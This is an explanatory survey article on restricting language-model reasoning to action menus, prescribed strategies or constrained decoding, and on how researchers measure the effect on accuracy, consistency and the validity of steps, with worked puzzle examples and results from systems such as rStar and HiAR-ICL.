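# Restricting language model reasoning to permitted actions or prescribed strategies, and the effect on reliability

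## What it means to restrict how a model reasons

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to continue text. It answers a question by adding one small piece of text at a time. On problems that take several steps, current models usually write out some working before they answer. This working can follow whatever course the model's training makes likely, or users can restrict it to a fixed list of permitted moves, a named strategy, or a set of viewpoints to consider in turn. Users hope these restrictions will reduce errors, or at least make them easier to find. Researchers disagree about whether they do either, partly over the evidence and partly because "restricting" a model can refer to several quite different interventions and "reliability" to several different results.

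### Tokens, sampling and chains of thought

The pieces of text are called tokens, and they can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, and at each step it assigns every one a probability of coming next, given the text so far. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. This drawing is called sampling, and two settings control how random it is. A low temperature shifts probability towards the most likely tokens (at zero the program simply takes the top one), while a high temperature spreads it more evenly. Top-p limits the draw to the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach p. *Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wisniewski and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of solving logic puzzles at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9, which leaves a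 fair amount to chance. With such settings, a model given the same question twice will word its response differently and sometimes give a different answer.

A chain of thought is the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Mathematically it is text like any other. Xiong, Payani and Fekri (2026), in *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling*, write it as a sequence of tokens c[1], …, c[L] whose probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the ones before:

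$$p(c[1{:}L]) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} p(c[l] \mid c[1{:}l-1])$$

The model then generates its answer conditioned on the whole chain of reasoning. An early token in that chain changes the probabilities of everything later, including the answer, which is why restricting the reasoning can affect the answer. A restriction can steer the model away from good early steps as well as bad ones.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before its answer. Developers usually train it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training raises the probability of outputs that earned a reward, typically for a correct final answer. Many reasoning models also separate the reasoning from the answer. In the format that *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes, a pair of tags encloses the reasoning, and everything after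 the closing tag counts as the answer. Software can therefore apply a rule to only one part.

### One puzzle, three ways of working

TruthQuest, one of the two puzzle collections that Zhang and colleagues used, contains 2,400 problems about people who either always tell the truth or always lie. In one problem, A says "if C is a truth-teller, B is a liar", B says "A is a truth-teller if and only if C is a liar", and C says "A is a truth-teller". The solution is that A and C tell the truth and B lies.

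Free reasoning is a chain of thought with no prescribed actions, strategy, perspective or format. On this puzzle it might run:

> If B tells the truth, exactly one of A and C is truthful. But C vouches for A, so A and C are either both truthful or both lying. So B is lying. That makes the second half of A's statement true, so A's statement holds whatever C is. A is therefore truthful, and so is C.

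The passage starts by trying out an assumption, then drops it and finishes by deduction. Zhang and colleagues found similar mixtures when they labelled answers to a prompt that named no strategy, and some answers counted under more than one strategy.

A reasoning strategy prescribes a way through the whole problem. Zhang and colleagues prescribed four, including "supposition following", for which the prompt first lists the possible propositions, then tells the model to suppose one of them true or false, trace the consequences, and turn to the alternative if a contradiction appears. A model that follows this strategy might reason as follows. The propositions are that A, B and C are each truth-tellers. Suppose A lies. A's "if" statement is then false, which requires its first half to be true and its second half false, so B and C are both truth-tellers. But C says that A tells the truth, which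 contradicts the supposition. So suppose instead that A tells the truth. C's statement is then true, so C is a truth-teller, and A's statement therefore makes B a liar. This is consistent with B's claim that A and C are of opposite types, which is false.

Using "chain construction", another of the four, a model would instead identify the logical relations first, so it would naturally start with C's statement, which links C and A.

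An action menu works at a smaller scale. It leaves the route open and limits the type of each step to a fixed list of reasoning actions. With a menu of four actions (derive, split into cases, backtrack, verify), the puzzle might come out as follows:

1. *Derive.* C vouches for A, so A and C are of the same type.
2. *Split into cases.* Either both lie or both tell the truth. Take the case where both lie.
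3. *Derive.* If A lies, A's statement is false, so C is a truth-teller.
4. *Backtrack.* That contradicts the case. Drop it and take the other: A and C both tell the truth.
5. *Derive.* A's statement is true and C is a truth-teller, so B is a liar.
6. *Verify.* B's statement puts A and C in opposite types. It is false, which fits.

*DynaAct* (2025) describes the general form, in which the model selects an action at each step from a candidate set that a program may generate anew or a person may write by hand. Rules can also restrict the order of actions. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) includes a scheme in which the model can only ask a sub-question, answer it or finish, and the available actions depend on the current state. When a question is due, the model can only ask, and once it has asked, it can only answer or finish.

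Perspectives and output formats can also be restricted. A perspective, which some writers call a lens, is a viewpoint from which the model is told to consider the problem. For example, an instruction might have it work through the puzzle once from each speaker's side, asking what would have to be true if that speaker were honest. An output format sets the layout of the result, such as one line per person with a single word on it. Format is hard to separate from reasoning, even though the two seem unrelated.

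Experiments rarely compare restricted reasoning with reasoning that is free in all these respects. The "no strategy" prompt of Zhang and colleagues still includes instructions to explain the reasoning first, set out the answer in a given layout and think step by step. Their comparison therefore isolates the effect of adding a strategy to those instructions.

### Asking for compliance and enforcing it

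The same restriction can be applied in the prompt, in training, in a program built around the model, or in the decoder, the component that picks each token. These methods offer very different guarantees. For example, Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, a documentation page for its Claude models, describes a budget for reasoning tokens that is a target, which the model may undershoot by a wide margin, and a limit on total output that is a hard ceiling.

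Prompting a model to use a certain kind of reasoning makes that reasoning more likely but doesn't rule out any other, because the instruction is only more text for the model to condition on. The wording of the instruction also matters. Zhang and colleagues tried a bare definition of each strategy, a definition with a fill-in-the-blanks template, and a definition with abstract steps, and chose the last after reading a few outputs of each. With that wording, Phi-4, a fairly small open model, followed the prescribed strategy in 99 of 100 answers when the strategy was supposition following, and in 55 of 100 when it was merging statements into joint conclusions.

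Training does not enforce a pattern either, though it can make one habitual. Xiong and colleagues took long chains of thought from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, had another model cut them into steps and label each step, and trained on the resulting 80,000 or so examples. In their system, a planner writes a short descriptor for the next step, naming a mode of reasoning and a subgoal, and an executor then writes out the step. The two always alternate, but whether a step matches its descriptor depends on what the executor has learned.

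A program that runs the model can enforce a restriction as long as it can check whether an action complies. In *Constraints-of-Thought* (2025), each step pairs an intention in words ("reinforce a border", in a board game of conquest) with a restriction that a machine can execute ("place 5 troops on Territory A"), and the planning program keeps any action that breaks the restriction out of the search. Other programs search over types of reasoning action, and *Mutual Reasoning Makes Smaller LLMs Stronger Problem-Solvers* (2024) uses a numbered set of them. Such a program can enforce which action comes next, but not whether the model carries it out. It can select "verify", for example, but it then has to prompt the model to do the verifying, and the model may write three sentences that only restate step five in other words.

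### Constrained decoding, one token at a time

Enforcement is strictest in the decoder. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which leaves the model itself unchanged. At each step, a checking program tests every token in the vocabulary to see whether the text so far would still satisfy the rule with that token added. The program returns a mask of ones and zeros, and the decoder sets the probability of every failing token to zero and samples from the rest.

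Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write the step as

$$P_C(s_t \mid x, R, s_{<t}) = \frac{P(s_t \mid x, R, s_{<t})\;\mathbf{1}[s_t \in V_C(s_{<t})]}{Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_{s' \in V_C(s_{<t})} P(s' \mid x, R, s_{<t})$$

Here x is the prompt, R is the reasoning already written, and s<sub><t</sub> is the part of the answer already written. V<sub>C</sub> is the set of tokens that the rule C allows next, and the bold 1 equals one for tokens in that set and zero for all others. Z<sub>t</sub> is the total probability the model gave to allowed tokens. Dividing by it makes the probabilities of the allowed tokens add up to one.

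Suppose the model has worked through the puzzle and is writing its verdict on B, and the rule allows only "liar" or "truthful" at this point. For simplicity let each be a single token, and let three candidates share all the probability:

| Candidate | Model's probability | Mask | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| liar | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 / 0.70 ≈ 0.71 |
| truthful | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 / 0.70 ≈ 0.29 |
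| probably | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

Z is 0.70. "Liar" is two and a half times as likely as "truthful" both before and after masking. Within a single step, then, masking does not change the relative probabilities of the permitted tokens.

Over several steps, masking can change the relative odds of the permitted answers. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) point out in *The Format Tax* that the mask blocks a token that would break the rule now but takes no account of where the remaining tokens lead. Suppose the question is who tells the truth, and a badly written rule permits only two answers, "A only" and "C and A". Without the rule, the model would most likely write "A and C". It gives a probability of 0.9 to opening with "A" and 0.1 to opening with "C". The mask allows "A" because a permitted answer starts that way, but the only permitted continuation is then "only", to which the model had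 given a probability of 0.01. The output is therefore "A only", which is wrong, nine times in ten. If the model gives "and A" a probability of 0.9 after "C", its original probabilities were 0.009 for "A only" and 0.09 for "C and A", or ten to one in favour of the correct answer. Some methods try to sample complete answers according to these original odds, but doing so exactly is intractable, so they approximate.

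Here, the probability of the right answer in its permitted spelling rose slightly, from 9 to 10 percent. This agrees with a proof by Nguyen and colleagues that masking the answer cannot lower accuracy if the prompt, the reasoning and the expected format stay the same and the rule permits the correct answer. The rule removed the 89 percent probability that the model had placed on the same answer in the other order.

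In commercial use, the rule is most often a schema for JSON, a plain-text format that stores data in named fields. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* says that replies will match the customer's schema, except that a safety refusal takes precedence, a reply that hits the length limit may be incomplete, and capitalization in fixed values can vary. The service also adds a prompt that explains the format to the model, so customers get both the instruction and the enforcement and cannot tell from the results which of them had an effect.

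These rules often don't apply to the chain of thought. In vLLM, an open-source program for running models, the option to apply the output rule to the reasoning is off by default, according to vLLM's *structured outputs* reference page. The model reasons freely, and the mask applies only to the final output. This arrangement, called decoupling, can also use two separate calls, one to solve the problem in ordinary prose and another to put the solution into the required format.

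### Format, validity and reasoning constraints

Nguyen and colleagues sort the rules a decoder can enforce by what they rule out.

A format constraint fixes the layout of the output but not its content. For example, it may require a JSON object with one field for the reasoning and another for the answer, where the answer can be any string. For the three-person puzzle, it would require one field per person but would accept any string, such as "banana", in all three.

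Validity constraints use knowledge of the task to exclude answers that cannot be right. For problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the answer had to be an integer from 0 to 999. For a task in which the model joins the last letters of four names, it had to be exactly four letters. Given the names Selina, Tasha, Jarrod and Maddy, the model correctly listed a, a, d and y in its working but miscopied them as "aaday". Under the constraint, which contained no information about the names, it wrote the correct answer, "aady".

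A reasoning constraint limits the steps a model can take to reach an answer. One tested constraint forces the chain of thought to open with the words "Let's think step by step", with mixed results across models and tasks. This restricts the model very little, since it can write anything after the first six or so tokens, so the test provides little evidence about prescribed strategies or lists of permitted actions. Those are also reasoning constraints in the ordinary sense, but experimenters mostly impose them through a prompt or a surrounding program, where the mathematics of masking does not apply.

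The line between format and reasoning is also less firm than the taxonomy suggests. Anthropic's service puts out all the required fields of a schema first and the optional ones after them. A developer who marks the answer as required and the explanation as optional has written what looks like a pure format rule, and its effect is that the model commits itself to an answer before it has written any explanation. (A field that asks for the model's step-by-step reasoning may meet with a refusal, and Anthropic advises asking for a short explanation.)

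### Four meanings of reliability

Most of the experiments measure accuracy, which is the share of answers that are correct. A user cannot tell from accuracy alone how far to rely on any one answer.

Researchers measure consistency by repeating questions. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common-sense reasoning, runs each question ten times and counts a model as consistent on a question only if all ten answers are correct. A model with 80 percent accuracy may have 50 percent consistency if it is right every time on half the questions and averages six correct runs out of ten on the others. Some researchers check only whether the answers agree, so a model that always gives the same wrong answer, such as that all three speakers are liars, counts as perfectly consistent. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) separates stability across repeated runs of one prompt from stability when irrelevant details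 of the prompt change. Instability of the second kind can occur without random sampling. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) measures it with the randomness switched off, so that any change of answer between two paraphrases comes from the model.

Run-to-run variation can also make comparisons of strategies less reliable. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) tested ten reasoning strategies and found that their results over 30 runs overlap so much that comparing a single run of each can reverse their ranking.

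Output is usable if the next program can read it. This is measured by the parse rate, the share of outputs that fit the required format, which can differ greatly from accuracy. On a harder version of the last-letter task, with eight names, Nguyen and colleagues asked the small open model Gemma2-9B for JSON and got no readable output. When they enforced the format, every output was readable and 15.6 percent of the answers were correct. Their parser was stricter than many applications, since it rejected valid JSON that the model had wrapped in code-block markers.

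The remaining meaning is validity of steps, or whether each step follows from what came before. Suppose a model reasons that C speaks well of A, that people who speak well of others are usually honest, and that C and A must therefore be telling the truth, which leaves B as the liar. The answer is correct, but the argument does not justify it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring, like that of many such studies, looks only at the final answer and would count this as a success. Despite its name, a validity constraint would not catch the error either, because it concerns which answers are possible, and B being the liar is a possible answer.

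## The case for choosing each step from a menu of reasoning actions

Proponents of action menus argue that a model left to itself overuses a few moves and neglects others that would help. *Mutual Reasoning Makes Smaller LLMs Stronger Problem-Solvers*, which introduces the search program rStar, reports that many of a small model's wrong answers to word problems came from misunderstanding the question, for example by missing one of its conditions. A person who suspected such a mistake would restate the problem. A model reasoning freely may or may not do this, but a program that picks each move from a menu can make the model do it.

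A menu can also exclude loops that waste effort. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Constrained Monte Carlo Tree Search to Generate Reliable Long Chain-of-Thought*, describe models that endlessly split a problem into parts without getting any closer to an answer. A menu also makes the alternatives few enough to search. Five types of action over five steps give 5<sup>5</sup> = 3,125 sequences, whereas a program can't go through all the options if the model can write anything at each step.

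Nearly all the experiments on menus measure accuracy, so that is what "reliability" means in this section.

### How rStar searches over actions

rStar dates from 2024 and ran on models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Those models are now old and weak, so its scores are useful for comparing methods within the experiment and say little about current systems. Its menu has five actions:

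- A1: write one further step of reasoning.
- A2: write all the remaining steps, up to the answer.
- A3: ask the next sub-question and answer it.
- A4: answer that sub-question again, this time with worked chains of thought as examples.
- A5: rephrase the question as a list of its conditions.

Each action is a prompt. In one example problem, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each, and the model has to work out how much she has left. A5 has the model restate this as two numbered conditions followed by the question. Under A3, the model might then ask what the bagels cost and answer $15, and under A2 it could finish with $8. The program can choose A5 only after the original question, and A4 only after A3, because otherwise there is no sub-question to answer again.

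Monte Carlo tree search decides which sequences to try. This method, best known from programs that play Go, explores a tree of options through many trial runs and spends more of them where earlier runs went well. In rStar the question is the root of the tree, each branch is an action, and each node holds the text that the model wrote when prompted with that action. A path from the root to an answer is one complete chain of thought. A trial run, called a rollout, has four stages:

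1. *Selection.* The program starts at the question and moves down the tree, choosing at each node the branch with the highest value of a formula given below.
2. *Expansion.* Where the explored part of the tree ends, the program prompts the model with the permitted actions and adds the results as new nodes. It can add up to five versions of A1 and of A3, and one of each other action.
3. *Simulation.* It keeps choosing actions until the model reaches an answer or the path reaches a maximum depth, which is five steps for most tasks.
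4. *Back-propagation.* It scores the answer and adds the score to every step on the path that led there.

The selection formula, known as UCT, is

$$\text{value of a step} = \frac{Q}{N} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln M}{N}}$$

Q is the step's total score so far, N is the number of visits to the step, and M is the number of visits to the node above it. The first term is the step's average score. The second term, weighted by the constant c, is large for steps that the program has rarely tried.

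Suppose the program has visited a node ten times and followed a sub-question (A3) on six of those visits, averaging a score of 0.5, and a rephrasing (A5) on two, averaging 0.3. With c at 1, A3 gets 0.5 + 0.62 = 1.12 and A5 gets 0.3 + 1.07 = 1.37, so the next rollout uses the rephrasing even though it has scored worse so far. With c at 0.2, the values are 0.62 and 0.51, and the program chooses A3. In this way, the search tries neglected actions and drops them if they keep scoring poorly.

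The program has no access to the correct answer, so it scores an answer by how strongly a majority vote among sampled answers supports it. A popular wrong answer therefore earns a high score. rStar uses this method because asking the model to rate its own steps hardly worked in tests on RAP, an earlier search program whose only action is A3. Replacing the model's judgments of whether a sub-question was useful with random numbers lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, only from 24.3 to 22.9 percent for LLaMA2-7B and from 56.3 to 55.5 percent for Mistral-7B.

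After 32 rollouts, rStar uses a second model to help choose among the candidate solutions. The second model is given the opening part of a solution, cut at a random point between 20 and 80 percent of its steps, and completes it independently. In one example, the problem is to find abc given a + b = 8, b + c = −3 and a + c = −5, and a candidate solution gets −120. If the second model also gets −120 when it continues from the first few steps, the program keeps the candidate. If it gets −30, the program discards the candidate. The program then picks the remaining candidate with the highest product of search score and confidence.

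### How much of rStar's gain comes from the menu

The developers tested the menu by adding one action at a time, using LLaMA3-8B on 200 GSM8K questions. Sub-questions alone (A3) scored 70.5 percent. Adding rephrasing raised the score to 72.5, re-answering to 73.5, A2 to 74.0, and A1 to 75.0. The total gain is nine questions out of 200, and the last three additions account for two, one and two of them. Chance alone could move a score on 200 questions by about three points. The full menu also allows more than twice as many branches at each node as A3 alone, so the search became wider as well as more varied.

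The rest of rStar's system accounts for a larger gain than its added actions. RAP, which uses the same single action with its own scoring, reached 58.0 percent on the full GSM8K test with this model, while rStar's search reached 74.4 percent with a majority vote over its candidates. If sub-questions alone score about 70 percent within rStar, only four or five of those 16 points come from the other four actions and most come from the rest of the system.

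The fairest comparison in the paper is with free reasoning sampled many times. In that method, usually called self-consistency, the model writes 128 separate chains of thought and the most common answer wins. These are the results for LLaMA3-8B on GSM8K:

| Source of the candidate answers | Majority vote | Check by a second model |
|---|---|---|
| RAP (sub-questions only) | 56.6 | 57.3 |
| 128 free chains of thought | 67.6 | 85.1 |
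| rStar's five actions | 74.4 | 85.5 |

With a vote, choosing from the menu scores nearly seven points higher. Across the five models tested, this lead ranges from 1.8 to 7.3 points. With the second model's check, the lead shrinks to half a point here and to about one point for the instruction-tuned version of LLaMA3-8B. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require common knowledge, the lead is still two to three points with the check.

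The second model also explains rStar's most striking result, the rise of LLaMA2-7B on GSM8K from 12.5 to 63.9 percent. The menu and the vote raised accuracy only to 27.2 percent, and the second model's check added the rest. *Mutual Reasoning Makes Smaller LLMs Stronger Problem-Solvers* presents the checker, Phi3-mini, as a model of similar capability, but Phi3-mini, though smaller, solves 83.5 percent of GSM8K on its own. Accuracy barely changed when a model checked its own candidates, moving from 90.4 to 90.7 percent for Phi3-mini and from 88.7 to 88.8 percent for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. The menu seems to have contributed a few points, with the rest coming from checks by a much better model.

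Even those few points took a lot of compute. rStar generated about 367,000 tokens per question with LLaMA2-7B and 349,000 with Mistral-7B, and a run through the GSM8K test took about four and a half days on a single high-end graphics processor. If a free chain of thought takes 200 tokens, a generous estimate for grade-school arithmetic, 128 chains take 25,600, or about a fourteenth as many. Voting was also still improving at 128 chains, as doubling from 64 had raised LLaMA3-8B from 64.4 to 67.6 percent. The menu's lead over free reasoning might therefore be smaller if both used the same amount of compute.

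### Choosing the sequence in advance

Wu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Examples*, kept the idea of a menu but moved most of the search to a preparatory stage. Their system, HiAR-ICL, also has five actions: analyse the problem as a whole, write one step, write a full chain of thought, divide the problem into parts, and reflect on the work so far and refine it. It runs Monte Carlo tree search only on 200 practice problems. For each of these it keeps the best path, which it finds by the score

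$$\text{Score} = k \cdot R - (1-k)\cdot C$$

where R is the path's reward from the search, C is the number of actions in it, and k is 0.95. Each extra action thus costs 0.05. A three-action path with a reward of 0.90 scores 0.705 and beats a five-action path with a reward of 0.95, which scores about 0.65.

The system then keeps only the sequence of actions from each path, such as "analyse, one step, full chain of thought". Wu and colleagues call these sequences thought cards. The practice problems yielded 35 different sequences for GSM8K and 42 for MATH, a collection of competition problems. Given a new question, the system counts the conditions in it, picks the five cards whose practice problems had the most similar counts, and has the model work through each sequence. A process reward model, trained to rate reasoning step by step, scores the results, and the system takes a vote among the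 best three.

In one test, adding actions to the menu produced one of the largest gains in this literature. LLaMA3-8B-Instruct solved 17.8 percent of MATH with the chain-of-thought action alone, and 42.6 percent with "divide into parts" added. Adding the other three actions one by one raised the score to 43.2, 46.0 and 46.6 percent. On StrategyQA, the same additions raised accuracy from 68.4 to 73.4 percent, with only 1.5 points coming from the first.

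The jump from 17.8 to 42.6 probably overstates what a second action does. The scores in the one-action row, on both tasks, are identical to those that the paper gives elsewhere for ordinary prompting with a few worked examples: a single chain of thought, with no cards, no reward model and no vote. If the row is that baseline, the jump measures the arrival of the whole system. Other results in the same paper, all for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct on MATH, help to separate the parts:

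| Set-up | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| One chain of thought, no worked examples | 5.8 |
| One chain of thought, a few worked examples | 17.8 |
| Majority vote over four chains of thought | 28.8 |
| Action sequence written into the prompt | 32.6 |
| Random sequences of actions, in place of cards | 33.4 |
| Cards chosen at random | 39.2 |
| Matched cards, one result picked at random | 40.2 |
| Full system | 46.6 |

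A vote over four free chains accounts for 11 of the 29 points between the second row and the last. Random sequences from the menu score 4.6 points higher than the vote, but some of that gain may come from the reward model, which the vote did not have. Variety alone therefore helps modestly at most. Using sequences that had worked on some practice problem adds another 5.8 points, and matching them to the question adds 7.4 more. These figures suggest that a menu helps mostly by steering the model away from bad sequences, the part of their argument that proponents emphasize less.

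Matched cards without any verification, meaning no vote and no reward model, scored 40.2 percent, more than twice the score of a single free chain. This is the best evidence here that the actions themselves matter. Part of the difference may still come from answer format, since a few worked examples alone raised the model's score from 5.8 to 17.8 percent, which suggests that the model often failed to present an answer in the expected way. The advantage was also much smaller for Qwen2.5-7B, a better model, which scored 76.4 percent with a vote over four chains and 80.6 percent with the full system.

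HiAR-ICL took about 26 seconds per GSM8K question, including a share of the preparatory search, while rStar took 555. rStar was slightly more accurate on GSM8K, at 91.1 percent against 89.6, but less accurate on MATH. The comparison with voting is again unequal, because the full system works through five sequences of several steps each and adds a reward model, while the vote uses four plain chains.

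The row with the action sequence in the prompt shows that a menu can help even without a search program. Wu and colleagues told the model which actions to take and in what order. On MATH, this beat ordinary prompting with worked examples for five of the six models tested, including GPT-4o, a large commercial model from OpenAI, which rose from 76.6 to 80.8 percent. The sixth, Qwen2.5-14B, fell from 80.0 to 78.2. The cards also carried over between models to some extent. With cards produced by the much weaker LLaMA2-7B, GPT-4o scored 79.6 percent on MATH, compared with 77.2 for a vote over four chains and 84.8 for the system with its usual cards.

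### Rules of order and a trained scorer

Lin and colleagues went furthest in ruling moves out. Their menu has five types of action (understanding, planning, reflection, coding and summary), each with a few fixed prompts. For one version of the system, which the model itself guides, they added ordering rules modelled on how people solve problems. The chain must start with understanding, go on to planning, and end with a summary. It must include at least one reflection, and two steps in a row cannot be of the same type. From the halfway point, only reflection and coding are available, and a coding step is inserted if none has occurred.

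With a maximum depth of five, these rules reduce the 3,125 possible sequences of types to two. Both begin with understanding and planning and end with summarizing, and they differ only in whether reflection comes before or after coding. At that length the menu is almost a prescribed strategy, although the program can still choose among several prompts within each type.

In a second version, Lin and colleagues kept only the rules about the beginning and the end, and let a process reward model with 7 billion parameters choose the actions and judge the results. They compared both with ordinary tree search, in which the model proposes its own actions, on nine sets of mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-7B. The average accuracies were:

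| | Without the reward model | With the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tree search | 83.3 | 83.8 |
| Search over the menu | 81.7 | 87.1 |

On its own, the menu lowered the average by 1.6 points. On a set of Chinese middle-school problems, it lowered accuracy from 83.1 to 75.2 percent. Adding the detailed ordering rules brought the average back up to 83.9, slightly ahead of ordinary search and of a majority vote over free chains, which scored 83.3. With the reward model, the menu led by 3.3 points, while the reward model improved ordinary search by only half a point.

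One reading is that a reward model is more useful when it compares a few distinct actions than when it compares whatever the language model proposes. Without a good way to choose among the actions, a menu only removes options. This would also explain why HiAR-ICL did so much worse with random sequences than with matched ones.

The system drew most attention for the claim that it lets a 7B model outperform one ten times its size. In the first version of the paper, from February 2025, the 7B model with the menu and reward model averaged 87.1 percent, against 85.4 for Qwen2.5-72B, and led on seven of the nine sets. A June revision, *CMCTS* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), reports an average of 83.4 percent and a lead of 4.8 percent over the 72B baseline. Both versions claim a lead for the smaller model, but their figures are not directly comparable.

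In the February comparison, the two models did not have equal compute. The 72B model wrote an ordinary chain of thought, without search or voting. The 7B model ran repeated searches, wrote several candidates at each step, and had a second 7B model score them. Since a model's cost per token grows roughly with its size, the small model could write about ten times as many tokens for the same money, so the comparison could still be fair if the searches were short enough to stay within that limit. Majority voting with the same 7B model is a better control for the effect of the menu. The menu-based search beat it by 3.8 points, but only the search had the extra reward model.

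Research after rStar has likewise relied more on the scorer. In *rStar-Math*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), several of whom also worked on rStar, still use Monte Carlo tree search with small models, but they train both the model that writes the steps and a process reward model that guides the search. They report mathematical results that rival or exceed those of o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Because the training changed along with the search, these results provide little evidence about the effect of menus alone.

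### Planners that learn which action to pick

If the choice of action matters more than the menu, an obvious next step is to train a planner to make that choice. *Policy-Guided Stepwise Action Planning for Controllable LLM Reasoning* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) pairs a small planner with a frozen large language model. At each step, the planner looks at the state of the problem and names an action, which the large model carries out. Reinforcement learning trains only the planner, with a reward for correct final answers. Anyone who can run the large model can add such a planner without the expense of retraining the large model.

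Zhou and colleagues, who call their system PG-HAP, write that existing methods based on actions "often fail to consistently outperform standard generation", whether those methods only prompt for actions or retrieve or predict a fixed plan. They attribute the failures to planners that fall into repetitive loops or use the same pattern for everything. Because these researchers favour menus, their statement is stronger evidence than the same remark from a critic. It also agrees with what happened when Lin and colleagues removed the scorer from their menu.

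PG-HAP has a remedy for each failure. It counters loops by masking invalid transitions, much as constrained decoding masks tokens. The mask limits which action the planner can choose, but not the text the frozen model writes within a step. For example, a mask could rule out choosing "verify" twice in a row.

Fixed patterns are harder to prevent because training encourages them. If the plan "solve, then verify" succeeds on 70 percent of the training problems, reinforcement learning will make it more likely on every problem, including the other 30 percent, where a different plan might have worked. The planner then rarely tries the alternatives and cannot learn when they are better. To counter this, Zhou and colleagues add a reward for varied sequences of actions. The reward must be large enough to encourage alternatives, but not so large that the planner varies its actions where one plan would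 do.

They report higher accuracy than strong baselines on mathematical and commonsense benchmarks, with fewer redundant steps. The abstract does not include the size of the accuracy gain.

Li (2025), in *Policy Guided Tree Search for Enhanced LLM Reasoning*, trains a policy to decide whether to extend the current line of reasoning, branch off, backtrack or stop. rStar uses the UCT formula for these decisions, but a trained policy can avoid much of the compute-intensive exploration.

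*Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a learned controller to steer models that already write long chains of thought. At each step, the controller reads the reasoning so far and the remaining token budget, then picks a strategy and an opening phrase. The frozen model continues from that phrase, which preserves the flow of its text better than a separate prompt for each action would. The controller learns first from artificial examples and then by reinforcement learning that takes the budget into account. Across several benchmarks, the steered models matched the accuracy of full-length reasoning with substantially fewer tokens. This gain in efficiency is a more modest claim than rStar's and is easier to reconcile with the rest of the evidence.

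### How many problems a menu has to cover

A menu can improve every step and still lower overall accuracy if some problems need a move that is not on it. To see how these two effects trade off, suppose a problem takes n steps, each step succeeds independently with the same probability, and a single wrong step ruins the answer. Free reasoning with a success rate of p per step then solves a fraction p<sup>n</sup> of the problems. With ten steps at 95 percent each, it solves 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60 percent.

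Now suppose a menu raises the success rate per step to q = 98 percent. On problems that the menu can handle, accuracy rises to 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 82 percent. If the menu covers a share c of all problems and fails on the rest, its overall accuracy is c × q<sup>n</sup>, and it breaks even when

$$c = \left(\frac{p}{q}\right)^{n} = \left(\frac{0.95}{0.98}\right)^{10} \approx 0.73$$

A menu with this effect must therefore cover about 73 percent of problems before it does any good. The threshold depends heavily on the length of the problem and on how good the model already is:

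| Steps | Success per step, free | Success per step, with menu | Coverage needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 98% | 86% |
| 10 | 95% | 98% | 73% |
| 20 | 95% | 98% | 54% |
| 10 | 95% | 96% | 90% |
| 10 | 98% | 99% | 90% |

A menu helps more on long problems, because small improvements per step compound. As the last row shows, a model that seldom errs has less to gain, so the menu must have fewer gaps to be worth using. Experiments are needed to test whether strong models gain less in practice.

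The improvement from 95 to 98 percent is a demanding assumption, because it requires eliminating three out of every five errors. A "verify" action could in theory do this by catching and repairing them, but the small models in rStar's experiments were poor at checking themselves. When LLaMA3-8B-Instruct verified its own candidate solutions, its accuracy on GSM8K was 86.6 percent, compared with 88.7 percent when a simple vote chose the answer. Errors are also not independent in practice. A model that misreads the question at the start will get most later steps wrong, so one well-placed rephrasing may help more than a small improvement to each of the ten steps.

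The calculation also counts every uncovered problem as a failure, but most real menus include free reasoning as one of the actions. In rStar, A2 lets the model write the rest of the solution freely, and HiAR-ICL has a similar chain-of-thought action. Such a menu can in principle solve everything that free reasoning can, provided that the program picks this action when no other fits. If the planner recognizes half of the uncovered problems and sends them to free reasoning, which solves 60 percent of them, the coverage needed to break even falls from 73 to about 58 percent. If it recognizes all of them, the menu does at least as well as free reasoning at any level of coverage.

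The published benchmarks are a weak test of coverage. Most of the evidence for every system described here comes from school and competition mathematics, and rStar's developers added the rephrasing action after studying a model's errors on problems like those in GSM8K. The scores do include any problems that the menu could not handle, so a net gain on GSM8K means that the menu gained more correct answers there than its gaps lost. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully explore whether their set of actions was complete. A menu of "understand, plan, reflect, code, summarize" fits a problem with a numerical answer well, but nobody has shown what share of legal, medical or scientific questions it would cover.

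## The case for permitting only steps that can be checked

Someone who has to act on an answer may care more about whether that answer follows from the facts than about how often the model is right. Supporters of checkable steps accept that their restrictions may leave accuracy unchanged, or even lower it, in exchange for a record in which a program or a person can verify every step. In this section, "reliability" therefore means that the steps are valid and that, as a result, it should be possible to tell sound answers from ones that are correct by luck.

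A model can answer correctly by luck when a question has few possible answers. If it guesses on true-or-false questions, it is right half the time, and its explanation may read as well as a sound one. *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that manages a user's email. The user wants to be notified of any message from a manager, and has mentioned that they are on the research team and that Grace manages research. The assistant should conclude that it needs to notify the user when Grace writes. If it reaches that conclusion for another reason, such as that Grace writes often, it will eventually get a similar case wrong.

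### A logic tool that offers only valid steps

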